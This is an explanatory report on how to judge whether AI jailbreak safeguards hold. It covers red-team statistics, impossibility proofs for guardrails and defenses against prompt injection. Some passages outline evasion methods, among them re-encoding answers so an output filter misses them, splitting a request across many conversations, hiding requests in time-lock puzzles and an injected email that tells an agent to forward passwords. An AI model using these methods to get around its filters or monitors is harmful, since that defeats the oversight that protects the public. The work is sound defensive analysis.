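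Tests with safeguards switched off can't show how much effort a jailbreak takes. For example, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measured how well the models could attack a company network with their cyber safeguards disabled.

### Unprotected requests and open models

The evidence suggests that the best-defended models are becoming harder to jailbreak for biology requests. Public attacks stopped being enough, the time experts needed rose from minutes to hours, and Anthropic's testers needed at least twice as many attempts to find each flaw after the company changed the design. But AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the time of its 2025 report, so the evidence doesn't suggest that jailbreaks are being eliminated.

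The rise doesn't extend to everything the same models refuse. Davies described one model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Companies had focused on a narrow set of dangers, and classifiers trained on those dangers may not stop other harmful requests. This also explains why people can post embarrassing outputs within hours of a launch while the company truthfully reports strong safeguards.

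More intelligent models aren't automatically harder to attack, either. AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Resistance depended mainly on how much work companies had put into their defenses. A company that stops investing in defenses should therefore expect the effort needed to attack its models to level off or fall, since attackers will keep improving.

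Models with *open weights*, which anyone can download and run, are harder still to protect. Users control the computer the model runs on, so they can switch off any separate safety classifier. They can also cheaply remove the model's training to refuse, and the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

An attacker can choose among all of these models, so public safety depends on the lowest cost of jailbreaking any model capable of doing the harm. If Grok 4.5 could help with a particular attack as well as Fable 5 could, making Fable 5 a hundred times as expensive to jailbreak would protect Anthropic's reputation more than it protected the public. Strong safeguards on one model help most when that model can do something dangerous that the others can't.

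Even then the advantage is temporary. In its 2025 report, AISI cited estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. During that time, safeguards on the leading models can keep a new ability away from most attackers while defenders prepare for its spread, for example by fixing software flaws the new models can find.

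## Estimating how many bypasses remain from a run of failed attacks

Testers of the best-defended AI models now work for hundreds of hours between bypasses. Four simple calculations, borrowed from medicine, software testing and ecology, give definite estimates of how many bypasses are left or how long the next one will take, but they all rest on assumptions that attackers often break.

### No success in 1,700 hours

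Anthropic reported more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming on the January 2026 version of its classifiers without a universal jailbreak. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is then e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. The highest rate that remains plausible is therefore

r = 3/T = 3/1,700 ≈ 0.0018 per hour

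or one universal jailbreak in about 570 hours. This is the *rule of three*. At any higher rate, fewer than one in twenty such campaigns would end without a success. The result is a limit and not an estimate, so the real figure could be one in 600 hours or one in a million. The testers also found one high-risk flaw that fell short of a universal jailbreak. For one success the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, which gives at least 365 hours or so per flaw of that kind.

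The upper limit depends heavily on what counts as one trial. Dividing 3 by the campaign's 198,000 attempts gives a limit of one universal jailbreak in 66,000 attempts. But *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adjusted to the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. If the 1,700 hours came from 40 people working separately (40 is an invented number), up to about 7% of new testers might succeed.

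Fixed lists of prompts have a milder version of the same problem, because many prompts are variations on one idea. If 520 unrelated prompts produce no harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. If the prompts come in families of 25 whose results are only slightly correlated, they provide about as much evidence as 150 unrelated prompts, and the bound rises to roughly 2%.

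A failed attack is also weak evidence if the attackers would have failed against a bad defense too, or would usually have succeeded against a good one. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, so one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds 85% of the time against an acceptable model, its failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A laboratory can estimate how often its testers beat an unsafe model by having them attack one with a known weakness, but Kaur found that laboratories almost never report such a result.

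Anthropic's earlier two-stage version provides a check on the rule. The bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, which implies an upper limit of one in 190,000 on the success rate per attempt. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* acknowledges that outside experts with automated tools did find universal jailbreaks. The limit may have been right for the bounty hunters, but it did not apply to people who searched differently.

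### Are the bypasses slowing down?

When a defense has had several bypasses, their dates may show a trend. Suppose that testers attack a filter for 100 weeks and get past it in weeks 5, 12, 20, 35 and 50. The *Laplace test* compares the average date with the midpoint of the period. For n bypasses in T weeks,

U = (average date − T/2) ÷ (T/√(12n)) = (24.4 − 50) ÷ 12.9 ≈ −2.0

At a constant rate, U would be this low only about 2.4% of the time, so the dates suggest that bypasses are slowing. But five dates are very few. A sixth bypass in week 90 would raise U to −1.2, and at a constant rate U would be that low about one time in nine.

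To estimate how many bypasses remain, one can fit the *Goel–Okumoto curve*, which gives the expected number found by week t:

a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the total number of bypasses that testers will ever find, and b is the weekly rate at which they find each remaining one. The best fit to the five dates has a = 5.1 and b = 0.037, which would mean that testers find nearly 4% of the remaining bypasses each week and have already found almost all of them. But totals of up to about 30 are also consistent with the dates at the usual 95% level, so the data can't distinguish a filter with no bypasses left from one with about 25.

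Both calculations assume steady effort. If the testers did three-quarters of their work in the first 50 weeks, the bypasses came after 7.5%, 18%, 30%, 52.5% and 75% of the total work, and U is only −1.0. In that case, most of the apparent slowdown came from a drop in testing, so it is better to measure the time between bypasses in hours of testing than in weeks.

The curve also assumes that every patch removes a flaw and adds none. But new code keeps adding flaws to browsers, and a classifier retrained to stop one jailbreak may start to miss another it used to catch. In either case, there is no fixed total of flaws to estimate.

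In the most thorough test of such curves, *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) fitted eight of them to the early months of 30 releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari, then compared the predictions with the vulnerabilities found later. One curve, which had the same form as Goel–Okumoto, fitted acceptably during a release's first year but so poorly afterward that the paper rejected it for releases one to three years old. A straight line, which never levels off, predicted best during the first year. None of the eight predicted well 24 months ahead.

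S-shaped curves did better on releases more than a year old, but the inventors of the most successful one suggested that discoveries can level off because people lose interest in searching a program once it is out of date. A curve fitted to such a record would predict few further discoveries even if many flaws remained.

Anthropic's counts allow a comparison between versions instead of dates. Testers found 13 high-risk flaws in 695,000 attempts on the original design and one in 198,000 on the January version. If the two were equally hard to break, a result at least this lopsided would still occur about 15% of the time. Pooling the three later versions gives eight flaws in 993,000 attempts and lowers that chance to between 4% and 5%. The evidence that the later designs as a group improved on the original is therefore stronger than the evidence for the January version alone. Both calculations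 treat attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Kinds of bypass seen only once

Sometimes the more useful question is whether the next report will reveal anything new. Suppose a laboratory sorts 200 jailbreak reports into kinds and finds that 10 of them are the only report of their kind. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next report is of a new kind is

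reports of kinds seen once ÷ all reports = 10/200 = 5%

This is because there is a 10 in 200 chance that a report picked at random from the 200 is of a kind not found among the other 199. The next report should have about the same chance of being new, provided that it comes from the same source as the others.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this method from ecology to software testing. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs, and Böhme counted each route that an input takes through the software as a species. In one run on an image-processing library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours, and 447 routes had come up exactly once. That implied the fuzzer would find a new route about every minute and a half. After 24 hours the estimate was one every 15 minutes.

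Judging by the time since the last discovery would have led to the opposite conclusion, because that time was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark. A single recent bypass or quiet month is similarly poor evidence of how many kinds of bypass remain.

A related formula, *Chao1*, estimates the number of unseen kinds by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. If five of the laboratory's kinds have two reports each, the estimate is about 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 unseen kinds. After 12 hours, the formula put the total number of routes that Böhme's fuzzer would eventually find at about 6,370. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 and the estimated total had dropped to 5,408, so the early estimate had overstated how many remained.

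Böhme also forecast how much of the library's code the fuzzer would reach and checked the forecasts against the results. Eight of the eleven forecasts were within one percentage point. The least accurate, made ten minutes into the run, was that the fuzzer would reach 71.7% by the fifteenth minute, when it actually reached 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to the fuzzer building on inputs that worked. Human attackers also try variations on a new trick, so several new kinds of bypass can follow quickly.

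Small samples are another weakness. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general formula for a guaranteed bound on the error of the Good–Turing estimate. With 200 independent reports, the bound is 36 percentage points in either direction, so the true value could be as high as 41% when the estimate is 5%. Actual errors are usually far smaller, but guaranteeing an error of at most five points would take more than 10,000 reports.

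Jailbreak reports aren't independent draws. If one jailbreak spreads online and 200 people report copies of it, the estimate drops from 10/200 to 10/400, or 2.5%, although nobody has searched harder for new kinds of jailbreak. A bounty that pays only the first person to report a flaw makes the estimate far too high, because few people submit duplicates and almost every kind appears only once.

There is little evidence on how often such estimates are right for real software, because nobody knows the true totals. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, planned to test twelve formulas on artificial programs whose totals they would know. They also proposed checking whether an estimate changes when the same data is grouped into longer or shorter periods. This check doesn't require knowing the true total, and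 a reliable estimate shouldn't change much.

### Two teams and their overlap

*Capture–recapture* compares what two teams find on their own. Biologists use it to count fish by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose that team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. Team B found a quarter of team A's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all flaws, its 15 imply a total of

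20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

The teams have found 30 different flaws between them, which leaves 30 of the estimated 60. Chapman's correction, a standard one for small numbers, lowers the estimated total to 55. The approximate 95% range for the total runs from 30, the number already found, to about 83.

This works only if team B is just as likely to find a flaw that team A found as one that team A missed. Teams that use the same methods tend to find the same flaws. If a product had 60 flaws that those methods could find and 240 that they couldn't, the teams could still produce the lists above, and the calculation would give 60 instead of 300.

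Teams that divide up the work cause the opposite error, because their findings overlap less and the estimated total comes out too high. For example, *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes two automatic searches for citations, one by label and one by name. Only about a fifth of the citations found by label also turned up by name, partly because writers normally use one or the other.

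Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method by estimating how many AI agent actions were missing from every log and comparing the estimates with a separate ledger that counted all the actions. In the main live test, the 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 runs set aside for technical problems are counted as failures. Two of the kinds of log tended to lose records at the same time, and with those two alone, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The method worked because a third record, of what the agents had changed, failed for different reasons.

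In a simulation, Theodoro then made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that this third record could not show. The share of ranges containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%, but the ranges were hardly wider, so someone looking only at the output would not have noticed the problem. The same can happen with two red teams, so a laboratory has to check for independence by examining how the teams worked. A second team of a given size is worth more if its methods differ from the first team's.

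Two further conditions are hard to meet in security. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) notes that it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and every wrong match changes the overlap. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) says the estimate applies to code that isn't changing. If the laboratory patches team A's flaws before team B starts, the overlap will be zero and the calculation will fail.

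### When the search method changes

Even a record that meets every assumption covers only the attack methods in use at the time. Anthropic's first public test of its classifiers took about 3,700 hours of human effort and produced one universal jailbreak, which puts the 95% upper limit at one per about 780 hours. Earlier automated attacks gave no reason for concern either, since AISI found that simple random search failed even against basic classifiers. AISI's own automated attack, which took months to develop, then succeeded against a later version of the defense for $330 in queries.

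No one could have predicted this from the 3,700 hours of testing. The human testers' success rate may not have changed, but it was no longer the one that mattered once another method was available. AISI notes that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, so the old limit could still be useful for those attackers.

More testing with old methods cannot remove this uncertainty. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that somebody invents a method that works. The chance that the defense lasts three years is then at most 0.8³, or 51%, whether its testers have spent 1,700 hours on it or 17,000. The 20% is hypothetical, and a real figure would have to come from judgment about AI research and from how often new methods have broken similar defenses.

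A 2026 forecast of published software flaws ran low for a related reason. In February, FIRST, an association of security response teams, predicted about 59,400 new entries in the public catalog of flaws that year, with a 90% range from 30,000 to 118,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). FIRST had built the forecast from past records, and by the end of April entries were running 46% above its projection for those months. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, reports that the forecasters attributed the excess to changes in how people find and report flaws, including the use of AI, rather than to worse software.

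Reporting may have mattered as much as discovery. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) attributes almost all of the excess up to April to two organizations that had scaled up sharply. But monthly disclosures kept rising, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures cited in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). The security company DefectDojo reports in *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September* that the total had passed the revised full-year forecast of 66,000 by September. At August's pace, the year would end somewhat above 100,000, far beyond either central forecast but still inside February's 90% range.

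Anyone estimating how many bypasses remain in an AI safeguard should make a separate estimate for each search method, and start a new one when a new method appears, because hours that people spent typing prompts don't count as hours of testing against automated search.

### What a laboratory would have to publish

Outsiders can rarely run any of these calculations on an AI safeguard. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. In that result, from the report on Anthropic's Claude 2, the model did worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But the testers had collected five answers to each prompt, and the report doesn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Users would want to know the rate per answer, because individual answers are what they receive.

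| Calculation | What outsiders need |
|---|---|
| Rule of three | Hours and attempts by every tester, including those who found nothing; the number of separate campaigns; the definition of success |
| Laplace test and Goel–Okumoto curve | The date of each bypass and the hours of testing completed by then; the dates of patches and new versions |
| Good–Turing and Chao1 | The number of reports of each kind, including duplicates |
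| Capture–recapture | Each team's full list, including flaws another team had already reported; the version each team attacked; any methods or findings the teams shared |

Anthropic's totals for the January version are enough to apply the rule of three but not the other methods. To allow all four, a laboratory should also describe in general terms how testers searched for bypasses, say when their approach changed, and report how the same testers did against a system with a known weakness.

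It also needs to publish its rule for deciding when two reports describe the same flaw. Nguyen and Massacci found a Firefox flaw that had one entry in Mozilla's advisories but three in each of two other databases. A laboratory that split its jailbreaks that finely would count more kinds seen only once, and so get a higher Good–Turing estimate, than one that grouped them broadly.

None of this requires publishing a working jailbreak. A laboratory can label the kinds A, B and C and release only the counts, dates and hours. Paying a small reward for duplicate reports would cost more, but Good–Turing and capture–recapture can't work without duplicates.

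## Using proofs to check what a history suggests

A proof can establish more than estimates based on past attacks can. If its assumptions hold, a security proof rules out every attack of the kind it describes, and an impossibility proof does the same for defenses.

A record alone can't prove that a class of defenses must fail, because the next defense may work, as randomized smoothing did. Nor can it prove that a defense will hold, because the next attack may succeed, as AISI's automated one did. Theorems can prove such claims, but people tend to remember the conclusion and forget the assumptions.

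### Why antivirus software outlived a proof against it

A computer virus is a program that modifies other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Fred Cohen proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a virus. Computer scientists call such a problem *undecidable*. Cohen gave a short version of the argument in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) and expanded on it in *Computer Viruses* (1987).

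Suppose somebody has written a perfect virus detector. Somebody else can then write a program that runs the detector on its own code. If the detector classifies the program as a virus, the program does nothing. If the detector classifies it as harmless, the program infects other programs. The detector is wrong either way, so it wasn't perfect.

The argument also works against every patch. Adding this program to a list of known viruses creates a new detector, and the same trick produces a program that the new detector misjudges. Cohen concluded that no detector catches every virus, although any particular virus can be caught by some detector.

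People have found antivirus software useful since 1987, although this theorem might have suggested then that it had no future. The theorem is about a detector that is right about every possible program. An antivirus company only has to catch most of the viruses its customers are likely to meet, and it can add detection for new ones as they appear. Cohen considered accepting some false positives and some missed viruses to catch a large number. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur, two of whom worked for the antivirus company Comodo, reviewed several other undecidable problems in analyzing malicious software and what analysts can still do in practice.

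Cohen's theorem rules out perfect virus detection, but it doesn't show how much effort evasion takes or whether antivirus software is worth buying.

### Guardrails that judge what a model writes

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) applies similar reasoning to *guardrails*, the checks that companies place between an AI model and the outside world. If the model can produce any finite text, a guardrail can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden.

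An algorithm can easily check outputs against a list of banned phrases, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it would do something harmful when run. Every guardrail against harmful programs therefore misjudges infinitely many outputs, and one that never lets a harmful program through must also block infinitely many harmless ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) adds that no finite blacklist can cover such a category, because it has infinitely many members. The invented phrase filter has the same problem if one meaning can be expressed in infinitely many ways.

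A guardrail that makes infinitely many errors can still make them very rarely. Amer and colleagues show that, for any given pattern of use, some guardrail blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks a permitted output. It allows a huge but finite list of harmless texts and blocks everything else. Compiling that list may be hopeless in practice, but because such a guardrail exists, the theorem doesn't imply a minimum error rate. Real models also have a maximum output length, and for outputs of limited length a perfect guardrail exists in principle.

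### Disguised answers and divided requests

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, reached a harsher conclusion that holds even with a length limit. They assume that:

- the model will re-encode its answer in any reversible way the user asks for
- the filter sees only the answer and doesn't know the encoding
- a disguised text is as forbidden as the original if the user can decode it.

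Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others. Some encoding will turn a forbidden text into a permitted one. The filter can't determine whether that permitted text encodes a forbidden one, so to be safe it must block the text. The same is true of every other permitted text, so the only consistent policies are to block everything or to block nothing.

A perfect guardrail for short outputs is still possible under Amer and colleagues' definition because they treat the forbidden texts as a fixed set, regardless of who reads them. For Glukhov and colleagues, whether a text is forbidden depends on what the reader can decode, which is closer to what a defender cares about.

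The proof's weak point is its assumption about the filter. The paper acknowledges that the proof doesn't cover filters that also read the user's request or the model's internal activity, and Anthropic's January 2026 classifiers do both. Anthropic's first version judged answers in isolation, and its weakness suggests that the gap the theorem describes exists in practice, but that defenders can narrow it by giving the filter more information.

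Giving a filter more of one conversation doesn't help if a user collects harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something harmful. Glukhov and colleagues show that, in the extreme case, a filter that permits only two different answers could still leak any forbidden text, because each choice between them conveys one bit. At eight bits per character, a 2,000-character text would take 16,000 conversations, which a company could easily notice. The user must also know how the pieces fit together, and someone who knows that may not need much help. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, instead of relying on a better filter.

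### Behavior that training reduces but doesn't remove

Companies train models to behave well, which makes bad behavior rare but may not eliminate it. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that if any chance of bad behavior remains, some prompt can bring that behavior out.

They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, where α is the bad part's share before anyone enters a prompt. They also assume that the two parts write differently enough to tell apart, however long the text becomes. The main step is Bayes' rule. A model continues a text in the way that its beginning suggests, so each sentence typical of the bad part shifts the odds toward that part by a factor of roughly e^β, where β measures how different the two parts are:

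odds after n sentences ≈ α/(1 − α) × e^(βn)

The second factor grows exponentially, so a long enough prompt can overcome any α above zero. A sufficient length, in sentences, is

n = (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

where ε is how close the model's behavior must come to that of the bad part. For two behaviors of Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. If log(1/α) is 20, β is 5 and ε is 0.05, the bad part's share is about two in a billion, but five sentences are enough to bring it out. Making it 100 times rarer would add slightly less than one sentence. So would having the model write 100 answers and show only the best-behaved one.

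Wolf and colleagues couldn't isolate the bad part of a real model, so they used a copy trained to behave badly as a stand-in. In their tests, a Llama 2 chat model lost its good behavior within a few sentences, about as the theory predicts. But they had trained the tested behavior into the copy, and the experiments don't show that every unwanted behavior remains in every model.

The theorem fits the early ChatGPT jailbreaks well, since those models depended heavily on training and users could keep rewriting their prompts. It doesn't cover a separate classifier that blocks the prompt or the answer. It also guarantees that a suitable prompt exists but doesn't establish how long an attacker would take to find it.

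### Filters weaker than the model they guard

To keep costs down, a filter that checks every message usually has less computing power than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no such filter can catch all harmful prompts without also blocking harmless ones.

Their proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working at once. Cryptographers have good candidates for such puzzles but no proof that they are secure. An attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the solution to a puzzle is the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

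Ball and colleagues had to design a model that looks for these puzzles and follows the instructions it finds in them. They concede that this may seem contrived, but point out that attackers have later exploited other weaknesses that once looked as artificial. Still, the theorem shows only that there is some model for which every prompt filter that uses less compute than the model can be bypassed. None of the public jailbreaks described so far depended on a time-lock puzzle.

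A second theorem covers filters that check answers, including filters with more computing power than the model. It applies when the harm in an answer is very hard to recognize, as it might be in a complex business plan. The two theorems support the claim that nobody can guarantee an outside filter will work for every possible model. That is narrower than Ball and colleagues' conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe. The theorems also don't rule out checks on a model's internal activity, such as Anthropic's probe.

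### What the seL4 proof guarantees

Proofs can also establish that a defense works. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. In 2009, Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, proved that seL4's C code behaves as its specification requires. The group later extended the proof to the compiled program and showed that the specification implies strong security properties.

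A proof can rule out whole kinds of flaw at once. seL4's developers list buffer overflows, null pointer dereferences and memory leaks among the errors that can't occur if their proof's assumptions hold. Browser makers have also aimed design changes at whole kinds of flaw, but they had to judge most of those changes by whether attackers still got through.

seL4's proof makes assumptions about the hardware, the boot code and a small amount of assembly code. A processor flaw such as Spectre could therefore leak data without contradicting the proof. seL4's developers advise people to worry about these assumptions rather than the proof, since the assumptions are much more likely to cause problems. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that the proofs don't cover every configuration of seL4, and that a system built on a verified kernel must also be well designed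 and correctly set up.

When someone breaks into a system like this, the log should record which assumption failed. If all of them held, the proof contains a mistake, which would be far more serious.

### Security proofs written by AI

Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years, which is more labor than most software projects can spare. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

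The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's program for testing open-source software with fuzzers. A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, while Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 MB, a set whose size is a number with more than 150 million digits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the compiled program for each of the 239 entry points will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check.

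The project also provided a rare test of whether a lack of reported bugs is good evidence that software has few of them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some of which had gone unnoticed for years in actively tested software.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a small, verified program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones. Nobody therefore has to trust Claude or read its 180 million lines of proof, but people do have to check that Claude proved the right statement. These proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors and to a model of the Linux environment, so they don't automatically apply to the same library on a typical laptop. They also don't rule out wrong answers that cause no crash, or attacks that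 corrupt no memory, such as the 14-flaw Chrome exploit of 2012.

Proofs like these need an exact statement of what must never happen. "No memory errors" can be made exact, but nobody has an exact definition of "no help with biological weapons". AI can therefore greatly reduce the work of producing proofs without making it any easier to prove that a safety classifier's judgment is correct.

### Keeping untrusted text from steering an agent

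For AI agents, defenders can sometimes replace a vague rule about text with an exact rule about actions. No algorithm can always determine from a program's code whether it will ever delete a file. But Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a ban on deletions perfectly if it sees every action in advance and can stop it.

Some defenses against prompt injection use this approach. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends building agents so that the untrusted text they read cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a prominent example.

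Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize today's email and send the summary to a colleague. One email is from a criminal and contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords. In CaMeL, one model writes the plan using only the user's request, and a second model, which can't take actions, reads the emails. The criminal's text may distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the plan. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against rules about how that data may be used.

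*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is. Ordinary software then enforces rules based on those labels, so security doesn't depend on a model detecting an attack. Most of the prompt injection defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke depended on a model detecting or ignoring malicious text.

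The guarantee depends on the rules and the software that enforces them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and that features inherited from Python prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. Some tasks also don't fit the design. For example, a user might ask an assistant to do whatever the manager's latest email requests, which doesn't fit because the plan has to depend on the email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* accepts this limitation, and considers general-purpose agents unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models.

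Cohen described a related problem in 1987. Tracking information flow exactly takes too much computing, so practical systems restrict anything that might have come from an untrusted source. More and more data becomes restricted, until people can barely share anything. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that existing tracking methods still slow agents down substantially and designers need better rules for relaxing the labels when it is safe.

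### Matching a theorem to a record

Before using a theorem to interpret a patch-and-bypass history, one should ask three questions:

1. Does the theorem's attacker resemble the real one? Compare their knowledge, access and computing power, and check that the theorem gives the defender the same information as the real defense has.
2. Does the theorem's goal match the defender's? A proof that perfection is impossible matters little to someone who can accept a few failures.
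3. Do the observed bypasses use the gap that the theorem describes?

| Theorem and record | Attacker | Goal | Bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen; antivirus software | Similar, since virus writers can test their work against detectors | Different, since customers accept some misses | Partly, since writers alter viruses to evade detectors |
| Wolf and colleagues; models protected only by training | Similar, if users can write long prompts | Similar only if the goal is to stop every jailbreak | Probably, though nobody can observe the "bad part" directly |
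| Glukhov and colleagues; filters that see only answers | Similar, if the model can follow complex encoding instructions | Similar, if a disguised answer counts as harmful | In some cases |
| Ball and colleagues; filters on current models | Different, since the proof needs a specially built model | Similar, if the goal is a guarantee | None known |

If all three answers are yes, further patches of the same kind can't achieve the goal, and the defender needs a different mechanism or a more modest goal. If only the third is no, patches may still remove the causes of current bypasses, but the gap remains and a future attacker could find it. If the goals differ, the theorem can't settle whether the defense class can work, and the record of attackers' effort is better evidence.

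For a security proof, the third question becomes whether any bypass broke the guarantee while its assumptions held. The first question matters just as much. CaMeL is designed for a trusted user and an attacker who plants text for an agent to read. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so even a perfect record against planted text would be no evidence that CaMeL can stop jailbreaks.

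## Deciding what to do about an AI safeguard

A laboratory that learns of a bypass can keep patching, add another layer, change the design, restrict access to the model, or make weaker claims about the safeguard. It will often need to do more than one of these, because a redesign can take months and attacks will continue in the meantime.

| Response | Evidence that favors it |
|---|---|
| Keep patching | Patches also stop variants of the attack, the laboratory notices attacks quickly, and one success does limited harm |
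| Add a layer | The new layer stops much of what gets past the others, with few extra false positives |
| Change the design | The same cause returns after several patches |
| Restrict access | One success could be grave, attackers can afford it, and no repair is ready |
| Weaken the claim | Somebody succeeded with less effort than the claim allows for, or nobody has tested the safeguard that hard |

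### Patching quickly

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that some jailbreaks will succeed, whereas most research on jailbreaks looks for a safeguard that attackers can't get past. They tested how well a company could block similar attacks after seeing only a few examples. In their setup, the company can recognize a harmful answer afterwards but not in time to withhold it. The company then uses a language model to write imitations of a successful jailbreak that ask for other harmful things, about 1,000 for each kind of attack. It uses these and some harmless prompts to retrain the classifier that screens requests.

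The team tried this on three models, including GPT-4o, with six kinds of jailbreak. After one example of each kind, new attacks of the same kind succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and altered versions less than 1/15 as often. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Without the imitations, the retrained classifier let through about 12% of attacks, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

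Peng and colleagues also had a model write text patterns to block. These worked well against the original attacks but noticeably worse against altered ones, as the invented phrase filter would. However, the altered attacks were chosen in advance, so even the better method has passed only a static test. The researchers acknowledge that attackers who know how a company responds may be able to design attacks that avoid its defenses.

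The Chinese company Sangfor has used a similar process in a real product since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that updating its classifier for a new threat takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over. Sangfor's staff had previously handled three or four a month.

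Each update starts only after staff have confirmed a threat and collected at least 30 examples, so any time before anyone notices the attack seems to come on top. That time can matter more than the repair:

harmful answers before the fix = answers per day × (days to notice + days to repair)

If attackers get 50 harmful answers a day, and the company takes six days to notice and one to repair the safeguard, the attackers get 350 answers. Halving the repair time reduces that to 325, while halving the time to notice reduces it to 200.

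The classifier in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) learns from prompts unlike those it has seen before, but Ming and colleagues point out that a harmful request in ordinary language may not look unusual. Sangfor hears about such missed requests mainly from customers, including a bank whose users were getting help with gambling.

Rapid response depends on learning from failures, so those failures need to be small. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on it alone where a single answer could do substantial harm. It is suited to stopping misuse that requires many exchanges, because the company has time to step in.

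It also fails for models with open weights, since the developer cannot monitor or patch downloaded copies. Any protection has to be in place before release. AISI mentions early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving harmless ones, but says it is unclear how precise or effective this can be in practice.

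### Adding a layer

Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the second misses 60% of the attacks that got past the first, 6% do. In general, for two layers that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, the share that gets through is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, about 0.56 in the 6% case. The second layer is still useful, because it stops four in ten of the attacks that reach it. But a laboratory that assumed independence would be expecting only a sixth of the successes it will actually see.

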